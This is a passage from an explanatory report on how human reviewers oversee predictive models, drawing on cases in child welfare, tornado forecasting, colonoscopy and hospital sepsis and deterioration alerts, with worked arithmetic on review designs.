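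Explanations are supposed to help people notice when a model is relying on the wrong evidence. Clinicians who saw explanations of the biased predictions still lost 9.1 points of accuracy, 2.3 points less than those who saw no explanation. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the experiment can't rule out either a modest benefit or a small harm. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar result from 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. AI raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, a further gain that was not statistically significant.

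### Rejecting a model after it makes a mistake

People also reject models that forecast better than they do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports that people who had seen a model make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) notes that repeatedly seeing the same mistake makes people rely on a model less, and cites a sales-forecasting experiment in which people overrode highly reliable predictions.

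A single mistake is usually weak evidence against a model with a long record. If 50 of its last 1,000 forecasts were wrong, another wrong one raises its error rate from 5.0% to about 5.1%. The reviewer should react more strongly if the cause of the mistake will also affect the next forecast. For example, a forecaster who discovers that a gauge is stuck has good reason to distrust every forecast that uses it until someone repairs it, so this distrust isn't algorithm aversion.

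Research on automation bias has mostly used tasks such as diagnosis and fault-finding, while research on algorithm aversion has mostly used forecasting. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task helps determine which bias dominates. Forecasts concern uncertain outcomes, so even an excellent model will sometimes be visibly wrong. Reviewers of flood forecasts may therefore be more prone to aversion than the mammogram experiment suggests. But the type of task can't determine this alone, since alerts and time pressure also encourage people to follow a machine.

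Giving people some control over a model's output reduces their aversion to the model. In experiments that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, people would knowingly accept lower accuracy to have that control. But their changes may make the forecasts worse, as the sales managers' changes often did.

Aversion and automation bias can occur in the same person. A nurse may accept every alert for months, see one patient collapse without an alert, and then start overriding the model's low-risk scores. The nurse's criterion has moved, but sensitivity has not changed unless the nurse has also learned to recognise when a score is wrong.

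### Call workers and a faulty risk score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff were less likely to follow a forecast when a software fault had made it wrong. Workers on the county's hotline decide whether to screen in a report of possible abuse or neglect, meaning to send it for investigation. Since August 2016, a model has predicted the risk that the authorities will remove a child from home or receive another report, and converted that risk into a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal scores 18 or more, the software labels the case a mandatory screen-in, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

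The fault caused some database searches to return zeros, as if a family had no history with the authorities. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. They studied 11,802 referrals in which workers had a choice, from before and after the county introduced the model.

Workers used the score but did not follow it blindly. Before they had the model, they screened in 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they screened in 71%. They screened in 66% of all cases that carried the label, and 57% of those that carried it only because of the fault.

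Workers responded more strongly to scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigations that followed supported some of these decisions. Among the investigated cases in this range, the agency provided services in more than half of those with scores that were too low, but in only 15% of the others. The decisions not to investigate can't be checked this way.

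When scores were too high, workers showed a clear response only in the highest range, and even there they investigated most of the cases with a false mandatory label. The direction of the error also mattered in a study of Maryland judges cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues. For violent offences, judges were more likely to follow sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly lenient than ones that were mistakenly harsh.

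The workers need not have recognised that any score was faulty. For example, two families might both have a displayed score of 6, which is correct for one and far too low for the other. From the calls and records, a worker would score them 6 and 16. If the worker averages each estimate with the displayed score, the results are 6 and 11, so the worker is more likely to investigate the family at greater risk.

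Simple averaging doesn't fully explain this behaviour. Workers screened in cases that deserved the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Here they seem to have relied almost entirely on other information. Either way, their own judgement limited the damage from the fault.

### What the call workers had

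The call workers had evidence that did not depend on the faulty calculation. They knew what the caller had said and could open the county's records, which still showed the family history that the model had treated as zero. A radiologist reading a mammogram sees the same image that the AI is supposed to have analysed and has no separate account like the caller's.

Access to good evidence can't be the whole explanation, because Skitka's students had instruments that they knew were always accurate. But they also had to follow a target with a joystick, and they had little practice at the task. The call workers had time to look through the records. They had also learned to screen calls before the model existed, so they knew how to reach a decision without it.

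The biased model misled the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment even though they had professional training and plenty of evidence besides the X-ray, possibly because their cases were harder to judge than those where a long record of previous investigations clearly contradicts a low risk score. The clinicians were wrong about 27% of the time without any AI, so they may often have had no firm opinion to weigh against a confident prediction.

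The county also expected its workers to disagree with the model sometimes. The score was one of several considerations, and workers declined to investigate a third of the cases labeled mandatory, even though overriding that label required approval. In the mammogram experiment, the first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave radiologists a reason to trust the next 40.

The display's design may have mattered too. Workers saw a score without an explanation or the values used to calculate it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think showing those values might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from opening the original records. Nobody varied these features experimentally, so the study can't show which ones protected the families.

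It also leaves open whether newer staff would do as well. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people who start after a model is introduced will learn to interpret the raw records as their predecessors did. If that skill came from years of screening calls without a score, the county's catch rate could fall as experienced workers leave, even if the model and review procedure do not change.

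## Working practices that make review better

Allegheny County's call workers had learned to judge reports before any model scored them. An organisation can have reviewers judge first in every review by hiding the model's forecast until they have recorded an estimate. This is meant to reduce automation bias, because a reviewer who has already written down 15% can compare that estimate with the model's 6%.

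### Judging before seeing the forecast

Psychologists call this kind of step a cognitive forcing function, which interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person think the case through. Medical checklists are an older example. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time.

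Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing steps more than tripled the share of right answers, though people without AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that the steps made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right (about 67% instead of 72%, by a rough calculation). Accepting every suggestion would have given the right ingredient 75% of the time, so none of these arrangements was more accurate than the AI alone.

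The three forcing steps did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer judging first to a simple delay. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. On the full task of picking both the ingredient and its substitute, the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

A later test that was closer to forecasting had a worse result. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing steps did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations when 373 participants made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

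Making an estimate before seeing the model's forecast may also lead reviewers to reject good forecasts. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found that psychologists trusted AI triage advice more, and accepted it more often, when it agreed with their own judgement. A reviewer who starts with a wrong estimate may therefore keep it even when the model is right.

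The practice is hard to combine with alerts, because a nurse who receives an alert already knows that the model has flagged the patient as at risk. A hospital could hide the score and mix in charts the model did not flag, but reviewers would then have more charts to read. Writing down an estimate also takes time, and if it adds three minutes to each of the 114 alerts in the earlier hospital example, reviewers need another 5.7 hours.

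### The Pittsburgh forecasters

Matthew Kramar, the science and operations officer at the National Weather Service's Pittsburgh office, finishes his own analysis before he looks at a map of AI predictions. He told Oliver Morrison of Pittsburgh's Public Source, a nonprofit newsroom, that if the map differs from his analysis, he has to ask himself why.

Kramar adopted the habit partly because of tornadoes in May 2024. Two days before the first of them, an AI model called Nadocast gave a 3% to 5% chance of tornadoes southwest of Pittsburgh, and the chance seemed to rise as the day approached. Kramar and his colleagues examined the underlying weather data, saw nothing worrying and concluded that the model must be wrong. Three tornadoes followed on 11 May. Six more came on 17 May, after the model had again shown a small chance. Kramar thinks in hindsight that the office should probably have issued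 some kind of alert.

The forecasters had made an independent judgement, so judging before they saw the model's forecast would not have prevented the error. They had no reason to think that Nadocast was wrong on those days. Finding nothing worrying in the data is weak evidence that a model is wrong if it can detect patterns that forecasters don't recognise. A forecaster who disagrees with a model but can't find a specific fact against it, such as a faulty input, can give the decision-maker both estimates.

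The two outbreaks don't prove that Nadocast was well calibrated, because days when it gave a similar chance and nothing happened don't make the news. Kramar said that when similar atmospheric conditions returned on a later 29 April, his staff understood the AI models better and were prepared.

### Showing the uncertainty

Showing a probability instead of a single value in a forecast display mainly helps the decision-maker, who can't apply an action threshold to a forecast of "minus 1°C". Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, asked people to decide whether to pay for salting roads, given a forecast of the overnight low temperature. Those who also saw how uncertain the forecast was made better decisions than those shown only the temperature. They took precautions more often when these were worthwhile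 and less often when they weren't, and they trusted the forecast more. Advice on whether to salt did not help on its own, but advice and uncertainty together gave the best results.

Showing reviewers a model's confidence is less clearly useful. One version of the meal experiment showed participants the AI's confidence whenever it was low. Buçinca and colleagues report that these participants did no better than people who saw only the explanation. They could see which suggestions to doubt but had no new way to find the right ingredient.

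A small probability is easy to dismiss unless the display also shows the usual chance of the event next to the forecast. Kramar said that a 3% chance of a tornado, which sounds negligible, was hundreds of times higher than average.

The display should also show each decision's action threshold. A 3% chance may justify calling in an extra forecaster but not cancelling a concert.

The country singer Morgan Wallen cancelled a stadium concert in Pittsburgh on 6 June because of the threat of severe weather. According to Morrison, six tornadoes touched down that day, but south of the city and hours before the concert was due to start. The organisers could not have learned from a regional probability whether the stadium would be in danger that evening.

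Displaying a probability costs little once the model produces one, but someone has to keep checking the model's calibration.

### Explanations a reviewer can check

Explanations often fail to expose a model's errors, as with the clinicians Jabbour and colleagues tested. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that examining every explanation takes too much effort, so people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. In their experiment, the screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so if the photograph showed rice but the list omitted it, participants could tell that the AI had missed it. Yet participants who immediately saw the suggestion and explanation rarely corrected such mistakes.

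*AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when they made checking the AI's answer easier than solving the task alone. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) adds that an explanation can also help by making the check more worthwhile.

Many explanations of forecasts are hard for a reviewer to check. A chart might show that upstream rainfall accounts for 40% of the predicted flood risk, but a forecaster can't tell whether 40% is right without redoing much of the model's work. Showing when each river gauge's reading last changed is more useful, because the forecaster can spot a stuck gauge in seconds and phone someone at the site to check the water level.

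Reviewers can check a forecast probability against similar past cases. Suppose the model gives a 6% chance of flooding while one gauge is out of service. If floods followed 6 of the last 40 such forecasts, the chance is probably closer to 15%. But with only 40 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 29%, so the display should show the number of cases as well as the percentage.

Reviewers also need a list of the conditions in which the model is known to fail, such as frozen ground or a steep tributary. An engineer has to keep the list up to date as the model changes. Even a current list covers only failures that someone has found, and reviewers may mistake a screen without warnings for proof that the forecast is sound.

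Letting reviewers change the model's assumptions can help too. *AI Watchdog* describes a design that split data analysis into editable steps and assumptions, which made people better at checking the results. A river forecaster could similarly run the model with 6 hours of predicted rain and again with 48. If the river floods only in the second run, the forecaster knows to check the later rainfall first.

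### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can catch errors that the first one misses. If each catches 70% of wrong forecasts and they work independently, both miss 9% of them (0.3 × 0.3), so together they catch 91%.

A second reviewer adds less if they see the first one's verdict. Suppose the first reviewer catches 70% of errors, and the second, after reading "no change" and a colleague's signature, catches only 30% of the errors the first one missed. Together they catch 70% + (30% × 30%) = 79%.

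Shared blind spots also reduce the gain from a second reviewer. Suppose each reviewer catches 70% of wrong forecasts, and 20% of wrong forecasts come from stuck gauges that neither can detect. Each reviewer must then catch 87.5% of the rest. If their misses are otherwise independent, together they catch about 98% of the rest, or 79% of all wrong forecasts. If the blind spot covers 30% of wrong forecasts, each reviewer already catches everything outside it, and the second adds nothing.

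A second reviewer can also add false overrides, so the organisation has to decide what happens when the two reviewers disagree. In the table, 100 of 1,000 forecasts are wrong, and each reviewer independently catches 70% of the wrong ones but overrides 10% of the correct ones. An uncorrected error does 10 units of harm and a false override does 1.

| Rule | Wrong forecasts corrected | Correct forecasts overridden | Wrong forecasts after review | Harm |
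|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| One reviewer | 70 | 90 | 120 | 390 |
| Two, and either can override | 91 | 171 | 180 | 261 |
| Two, and both must agree to override | 49 | 9 | 60 | 519 |

Letting either reviewer override a forecast leaves the largest number of wrong forecasts but does the least harm, because it catches more of the errors that do the most harm. If both kinds of error were equally harmful, requiring both reviewers to agree would be best.

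A third option is to investigate every disagreement. In this example, the reviewers would disagree about 204 forecasts, 42 of them wrong. A supervisor could seek new evidence on those 204 instead of all 1,000, though the organisation would still pay for two full reviews.

Actual pairs may do worse than this arithmetic suggests. In Skitka's flight simulation, adding a second crew member did not reliably reduce errors. Each person may check less carefully because someone else is also checking. Giving the two reviewers different evidence probably helps, for example by having one check the gauges and the other the radar. If each tends to catch what the other misses, the pair can do better than 91%.

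A model can also act as the second reviewer. Jim Kurdzo, a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory who helped train an AI model to recognise tornadoes on radar, told Morrison that meteorologists are still better than any single model. But he said a model could help when they are following several dangerous storms and overlook a less obvious one.

### Training on failures

Letting reviewers experience a model's failures has more effect than telling them that it can fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained people to run a process-control simulation with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some experienced failures of the aid during training, while others were only told that it might fail. Those who had experienced failures later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely.

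An organisation can train reviewers on its own past forecast failures. A flood service could replay the 2010 Nashville flood, giving trainees only the data that forecasters had at each hour, and ask when they would have stopped trusting the model. The exercise should also include forecasts that looked suspicious but proved correct, because trainees who see only failures may learn to override everything. This training mainly takes staff time, since someone has to reconstruct the old cases and reviewers have to leave their normal work to practise. The organisation can later plant similar cases among the forecasts under review to measure what share of errors reviewers catch.

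### Keeping up unaided skill

Reviewers who always work with a model may get worse at judging cases without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, which is a detection task rather than a forecasting one. Doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795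 unaided examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The AI may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the extra workload might explain the fall.

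The patients also differed between the two periods, although the fall in detection rates remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The fall was larger at the centres that had started with the highest rates, which would also happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

Detection with the AI on was also lower than before, at 25.3%, though this difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have lost some skill, and the AI may have made up for only part of the loss. Alternatively, something the researchers did not record may have affected all examinations, such as the workload or a change in patients.

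Budzyń and colleagues point out that a trial comparing examinations with and without AI would exaggerate its benefit if using AI had made doctors worse at working without it. In their data, detection with AI was 2.9 points higher than in unaided examinations in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than in the months before doctors began using AI.

A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which is quicker than using a measure that needs laboratory tests.

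| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they were using it. Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the periods before and after AI use. But the trial can't rule out a real decline, because the 95% confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of roughly five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

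Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. In *Reply to Henry and East*, another research team says its doctors' unaided detection also held up, but that the studies differ too much for definite conclusions. That team's study ran for three years, and Pedersen and colleagues note that ordinary experience gained over that time could hide a loss.

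Doctors also disagree about whether losing some unaided skill matters. In a reply to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the loss as "skill reallocation". Doctors who can rely on AI to spot polyps may pay more attention to other parts of the examination. They argue that this becomes unsafe if nobody keeps the skills needed when the AI fails or gives misleading results. They recommend scheduling practice without AI and measuring performance separately with and without it. In the same correspondence, Budzyń and colleagues say they designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

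Reviewers have more reason to practise without the model than people who only use it, because a reviewer's job is to notice when the model is wrong. But switching off a useful model can harm the patients whose cases serve as practice. Practising on simulations or old cases avoids this harm. Reviewers can also judge every live case before seeing the model's forecast, which gives them practice while the decision-maker still benefits from the model.

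### Time, staff and freedom to override

These practices all take time, and an organisation that adds them without adding staff may make review worse. Judging first raises the review time for the hospital's 114 alerts from 9.5 hours to 15.2, and a second independent reviewer doubles it to 30.4. A single reviewer who must cover all 114 alerts in a ten-hour shift has time to judge first on only 10 of them. If a manager requires it for every alert, the reviewer spends three of the roughly five minutes available for each chart on the initial estimate. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), too much disruption of this kind can overload people and reduce their performance.

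The hospital should therefore reserve the slower methods for patients close to the action threshold. It should also decide in advance which alerts reviewers can skip when there are too many, so they don't have to skim them all.

Reviewers also need the authority to act on what they find. Without it, Gaube and colleagues warn, they are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues list clear roles and enough time and resources among the requirements for effective oversight. These principles come from several fields and don't specify how many minutes a review needs, so a hospital has to find that out from its own cases.

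Reviewers with formal authority to override a forecast may not use it if overriding takes more effort than accepting. If accepting takes one click and overriding takes a ten-minute report, a tired reviewer has a reason to accept. The report requirement makes reviewers less willing to override without making them better at recognizing bad forecasts. Asking for a one-line reason in both cases equalizes the effort and gives the decision-maker the reviewer's reasoning even when the reviewer agrees with the model.

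Managers need to judge reviewers on many cases, not on single outcomes. A reviewer may be right to raise the forecast chance of flooding from 6% to 15%, but there will still be no flood 85% of the time. A manager who reprimands the reviewer after every road closure that isn't followed by a flood is mostly punishing good decisions, and the reviewer will probably stop making them.

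## Hospitals that separate review from response

A doctor on a busy ward may not have five uninterrupted minutes to review an alert, so some hospitals give the review to someone else, often a rapid-response nurse. These nurses go to patients anywhere in the hospital whose condition worsens. The table compares two such programmes with TREWS, in which the clinician treating the patient also reviews the alert. Kaiser Permanente's programme predicts general deterioration, and the other two predict sepsis.

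| | Advance Alert Monitor (Kaiser Permanente) | Sepsis Watch (Duke) | TREWS (five US hospitals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the score or alert | Remote nurses, but not ward staff | Rapid-response nurse | Treating clinician |
| Who checks it | Remote nurse, then rapid-response nurse | Rapid-response nurse, then emergency physician | Treating clinician |
| Who is told | Patient's physician | Emergency physician | Nobody else need be |
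| Who may act | Physician | Emergency department staff | Treating clinician |
| What staff record | Rapid-response nurse's assessment and action | Nurse's evaluation, physician's confirmation and progress of treatment | Whether and when the clinician confirmed the alert |

### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

Every hour, the Advance Alert Monitor estimates each ward patient's risk of dying or needing an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours, and it alerts the remote nurses when that risk reaches 8%. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that this threshold produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients and has a sensitivity of 49%, so the nurses receive no alert for roughly half of the patients who deteriorate.

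Kaiser Permanente first tried the programme at two hospitals in Northern California, where clinicians could see the scores on their own screens. Before extending it to another 19, the company removed the scores from those screens and had remote nurses review the alerts first. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) describes the new procedure. Remote nurses watch for alerts from all 21 hospitals day and night. When an alert comes in, a remote nurse reads the patient's chart and contacts the hospital's rapid-response nurse, and the two review the case together.

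The rapid-response nurse then assesses the patient and contacts the physician, who can start a rescue protocol, move the patient to intensive care or ask for an urgent palliative care consultation. Afterwards, the remote nurse follows the chart to check that the hospital has met the programme's standards.

Published descriptions differ on whether a remote nurse can stop an alert. Paulson and colleagues say that the nurse reads the chart and calls colleagues. But *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), says that the nurse calls only if the chart confirms signs of deterioration. A nurse who passes on every alert doesn't spare colleagues any false alarms, though the nurse can still prepare them for the case. Neither description gives the share of alerts that the nurses held back, so an outsider can't calculate the nurses' catch rate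 or false-override rate.

The programme needs dedicated rapid-response nurses who have no regular patients. AHRQ reports that each hospital needed 4.2 full-time posts, which at 40 hours a week each is exactly enough to keep one nurse on duty around the clock. The nurse must act on an alert within three hours and record the assessment and action in the patient's chart using a standard phrase.

AHRQ reports that compliance with these steps is consistently above 90%. But compliance measures only whether the nurse documented a response in time, so a hospital could score 90% even if the assessments changed nothing.

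### What the staggered rollout found

The 19 hospitals joined the programme one after another between August 2016 and January 2019, so Escobar and colleagues could compare hospitals that had it with hospitals still waiting. They recalculated the scores from stored records, including a year from before the first hospital joined, to find patients who would have triggered an alert if the programme had been running. This gave them 15,487 hospitalisations with the programme and 28,462 without it. Kaiser Permanente's *Real-time alerts associated with lower mortality* (2020) refers to these hospitalisations as patients, but some people were in hospital more than once.

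Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of patients in the programme had died, compared with 20.4% of those outside it. After adjustment for severity of illness, hospital and the trend over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). Escobar and colleagues estimate the absolute reduction at 3.8 percentage points. Because 8% of ward hospitalisations reached the alert threshold, that is about 3 deaths avoided per 1,000 ward hospitalisations.

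Nurses who hurry to flagged patients might neglect everyone else, so the researchers also studied patients who never triggered an alert. Those patients' risk of death was about the same with the programme as without it (relative risk 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.02).

The first three hospitals joined the programme in random order, but practical and geographical considerations decided the order of the rest. The first six hospitals to join contributed 76% of the hospitalisations with the programme, so the result depends heavily on them. Deaths may also have been falling anyway. Escobar and colleagues cite a study of 292 Australian hospitals in which mortality was already improving before a rapid-response system was introduced. Their adjustment for time trends should remove most of this effect, but only if the trend would have continued smoothly.

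It's also unclear how the programme would have saved these lives. Escobar and colleagues looked for changes in how often staff measured vital signs, which therapies patients received and what instructions patients gave about resuscitation, but found no clinically significant differences. They couldn't establish what clinicians did after each alert, or when, and they acknowledge that a broad change in the hospitals' culture might explain the improvement. The data may also have been too coarse to show the benefit of, for example, giving the same treatment two hours earlier.

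### Duke's telephone calls

Earlier automatic alerts at Duke University Hospital had caused alarm fatigue without improving outcomes. So when the hospital launched Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018, it sent the warnings to rapid-response nurses instead of the department's own staff. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff et al., 2020) describes how the team designed the workflow.

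Every patient who arrives in the department appears on the nurse's triage list. The software updates each patient's risk of sepsis hourly and checks every five minutes whether the patient already meets the criteria for sepsis. Red cards mark patients at high risk and black cards mark those who meet the criteria, so the nurse reviews forecasts and detections together. The nurse moves patients who need no further evaluation to one list and patients who need watching to another.

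An early version let nurses "snooze" a patient for 12 hours. The designers removed that option so that every patient stayed visible. This avoids the problem at Tufts, where muting an early false alert could hide a later, correct one.

The nurse telephones the emergency physician about every red or black card. The physician must review the case independently and confirm that the patient needs treatment for sepsis before the nurse can add the patient to the treatment list. This list tracks the tests and treatments due within three and six hours. The nurse also writes a note for the doctor who takes over if the hospital admits the patient. The emergency staff carry out all the tests and treatment themselves.

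In some of these calls, nurses probably tell doctors what they already suspect. The model's inputs include antibiotics and lactate tests, which doctors may order because they are worried about sepsis. These inputs make the model more accurate, but they also mean that a doctor's own suspicion can raise the score that a nurse then reports to the same doctor. To measure how much such a system adds, a hospital should count only warnings that arrive before the doctor has acted.

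Sendak and colleagues describe how Duke built and introduced Sepsis Watch. They set out plans for evaluating it but don't report whether fewer patients died.

### The work that nurses did not record

Telephoning the doctor was harder for nurses than the workflow diagram suggests. In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Elish and Watkins followed the introduction of Sepsis Watch and found that nurses did a great deal of unplanned work to make it succeed. They call this repair work because the system had disrupted how staff normally dealt with one another. A nurse who might not have met the patient was now telephoning a doctor who had, to suggest that the doctor had missed something.

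Doctors sometimes responded with indifference or suspicion, according to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, an article in WIRED. When they asked Dina Sarro, a nurse, why the system had flagged a patient, she had no good answer "because it's based on an algorithm". Duke's clinical leaders had chosen a model that was harder to interpret because it made better predictions. That choice was reasonable, since treatment for sepsis is much the same whatever its cause, but it meant that nurses had to justify scores they couldn't explain.

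The nurses adapted by thinking carefully about how to communicate each score. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, a talk with Sarro and a Duke programme manager, mentions that they drew on their knowledge of the team's schedules. They also had to manage the doctors' feelings and their own, which Elish and Watkins call emotional labour. A nurse might wait ten minutes for a doctor to finish with a trauma patient, then begin with the flagged patient's falling blood pressure and mention the score last. The official note would record the evaluation but not how the nurse got the doctor to listen.

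Elish (2018) draws on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation during the tool's development, and this kind of evidence can't establish how many patients benefited from the nurses' tact. Elish also co-wrote Duke's own account of the project, so she wasn't a complete outsider. Still, a hospital that copies Sepsis Watch could buy the same software and follow the same diagram but get worse results because its nurses don't know the emergency doctors or have no time for a difficult conversation.

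### Confirmation by the treating clinician

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) sends alerts directly to the treating clinician, who has to confirm them. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied the system at five hospitals, where it monitored 590,736 patients. Their main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS flagged before their antibiotic treatment began. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) includes the study in its review of hospital AI systems.

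Patients whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours were less likely to die in hospital than those whose alert went unconfirmed for longer. Adams and colleagues estimated the relative reduction in mortality at 18.7%, after adjusting for the patients' condition and severity of illness.

This may not be a benefit of review, because clinicians weren't randomly assigned which alerts to confirm. Suppose confirming an alert has no effect, and 1,000 patients with sepsis arrive on quiet shifts and 1,000 on busy ones. Overworked staff generally provide worse care, so 10% of patients die on quiet shifts and 15% on busy ones. Clinicians confirm 80% of alerts in time on quiet shifts, but only 40% on busy ones.

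| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert confirmed in time | 800 + 400 = 1,200 | 80 + 60 = 140 | 11.7% |
| Alert not confirmed in time | 200 + 600 = 800 | 20 + 90 = 110 | 13.8% |

The death rate is 15% lower among patients with a confirmed alert, even though confirmation didn't help them. Adjusting for how ill the patients were wouldn't remove the difference, because patients on quiet and busy shifts could be equally ill. Clinicians could also bias the comparison in the other direction if they are quickest to confirm alerts for the patients most obviously in danger.

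The analysis also leaves out patients who turned out not to have sepsis, so it can't show how well clinicians recognised false alerts or how much time they spent on them. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study is better evidence about the value of a quick response than about whether the hospitals were better off with TREWS.

### What separation can improve

The main argument for separating review from response is that it reduces interruptions for ward staff. Escobar and colleagues cite a study by Bedoya and colleagues in which ward nurses largely ignored an automatic early-warning score, and the score had no effect on deaths or intensive-care admissions. Kaiser Permanente says its remote nurses "curate" the alerts so that bedside staff avoid needless interruptions.

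Such a nurse should have many alerts to filter out. In Kaiser's comparison group, where nobody saw the alerts, 20.9% of the flagged hospitalisations involved intensive care and 14.4% ended in death in hospital. Even if no patient was in both groups, the patient survived without intensive care in about 65% of the flagged hospitalisations. Some of these patients might still have benefited from an earlier visit, but many would have recovered just as well without one.

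Suppose that 14 of 100 alerts are true, a positive predictive value similar to that of Epic's newer sepsis model, and that each alert takes a ward doctor ten minutes. The doctor would need 16.7 hours to handle them all. If a remote nurse reviews the alerts first and forwards 40, including 13 of the 14 true ones, the doctor needs only 6.7 hours. The nurse catches 59 of the 86 false alerts, a catch rate of 69%, but wrongly overrides one of the 14 true ones, a false-override rate of 7%.

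Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how the doctor would have handled all 100 alerts. A doctor who gave each one full attention would have found the patient the nurse missed. But if frequent false alarms had led the doctor to dismiss 3 of the 14 true alerts, the nurse's filter would save ten hours of work and leave two fewer patients overlooked, provided the doctor acted on every alert the nurse passed on.

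Remote reviewers also get more practice. The programme produces about 16,000 alerts a year, or roughly 760 per hospital, according to Paulson and colleagues. If 100 doctors at one hospital shared those 760 alerts, each would see fewer than eight a year. The remote team sees all 16,000 and follows the charts afterwards, which gives its nurses some of the practice and feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for reliable intuition.

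A separate reviewer may also find it easier to be impartial. A ward doctor with no free beds has a reason to hope that an alert is false. Sterz and colleagues warn about this kind of role conflict. The remote nurse doesn't have to find the bed, but a rapid-response nurse at Duke had other clinical duties across the hospital and might also be tempted to classify a doubtful patient as needing no further evaluation.

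### Delay, distance and authority

Each hand-off takes time. Kaiser Permanente's model gives a 12-hour warning, so a response at the three-hour limit still leaves nine hours. The same limit would be too slow for a patient who already has sepsis and needs antibiotics within the hour. Duke's direct telephone call makes sense for an emergency department, and a hospital might reasonably drop the intermediary for its most urgent alerts. An organisation can decide whether to keep the intermediary by comparing the time its review takes with the time left to act.

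The remote nurse also can't see the patient. The nurse first judges the alert from the same electronic record that supplied the model, so this review is least likely to help when the record is wrong or incomplete. If a bedside nurse has noticed that a patient is newly confused but hasn't yet charted it, that information reaches neither the model nor the remote nurse. Kaiser Permanente's design partly makes up for this by having a rapid-response nurse assess the patient in person, but only if the remote nurse hasn't already dismissed the alert based on the chart alone.

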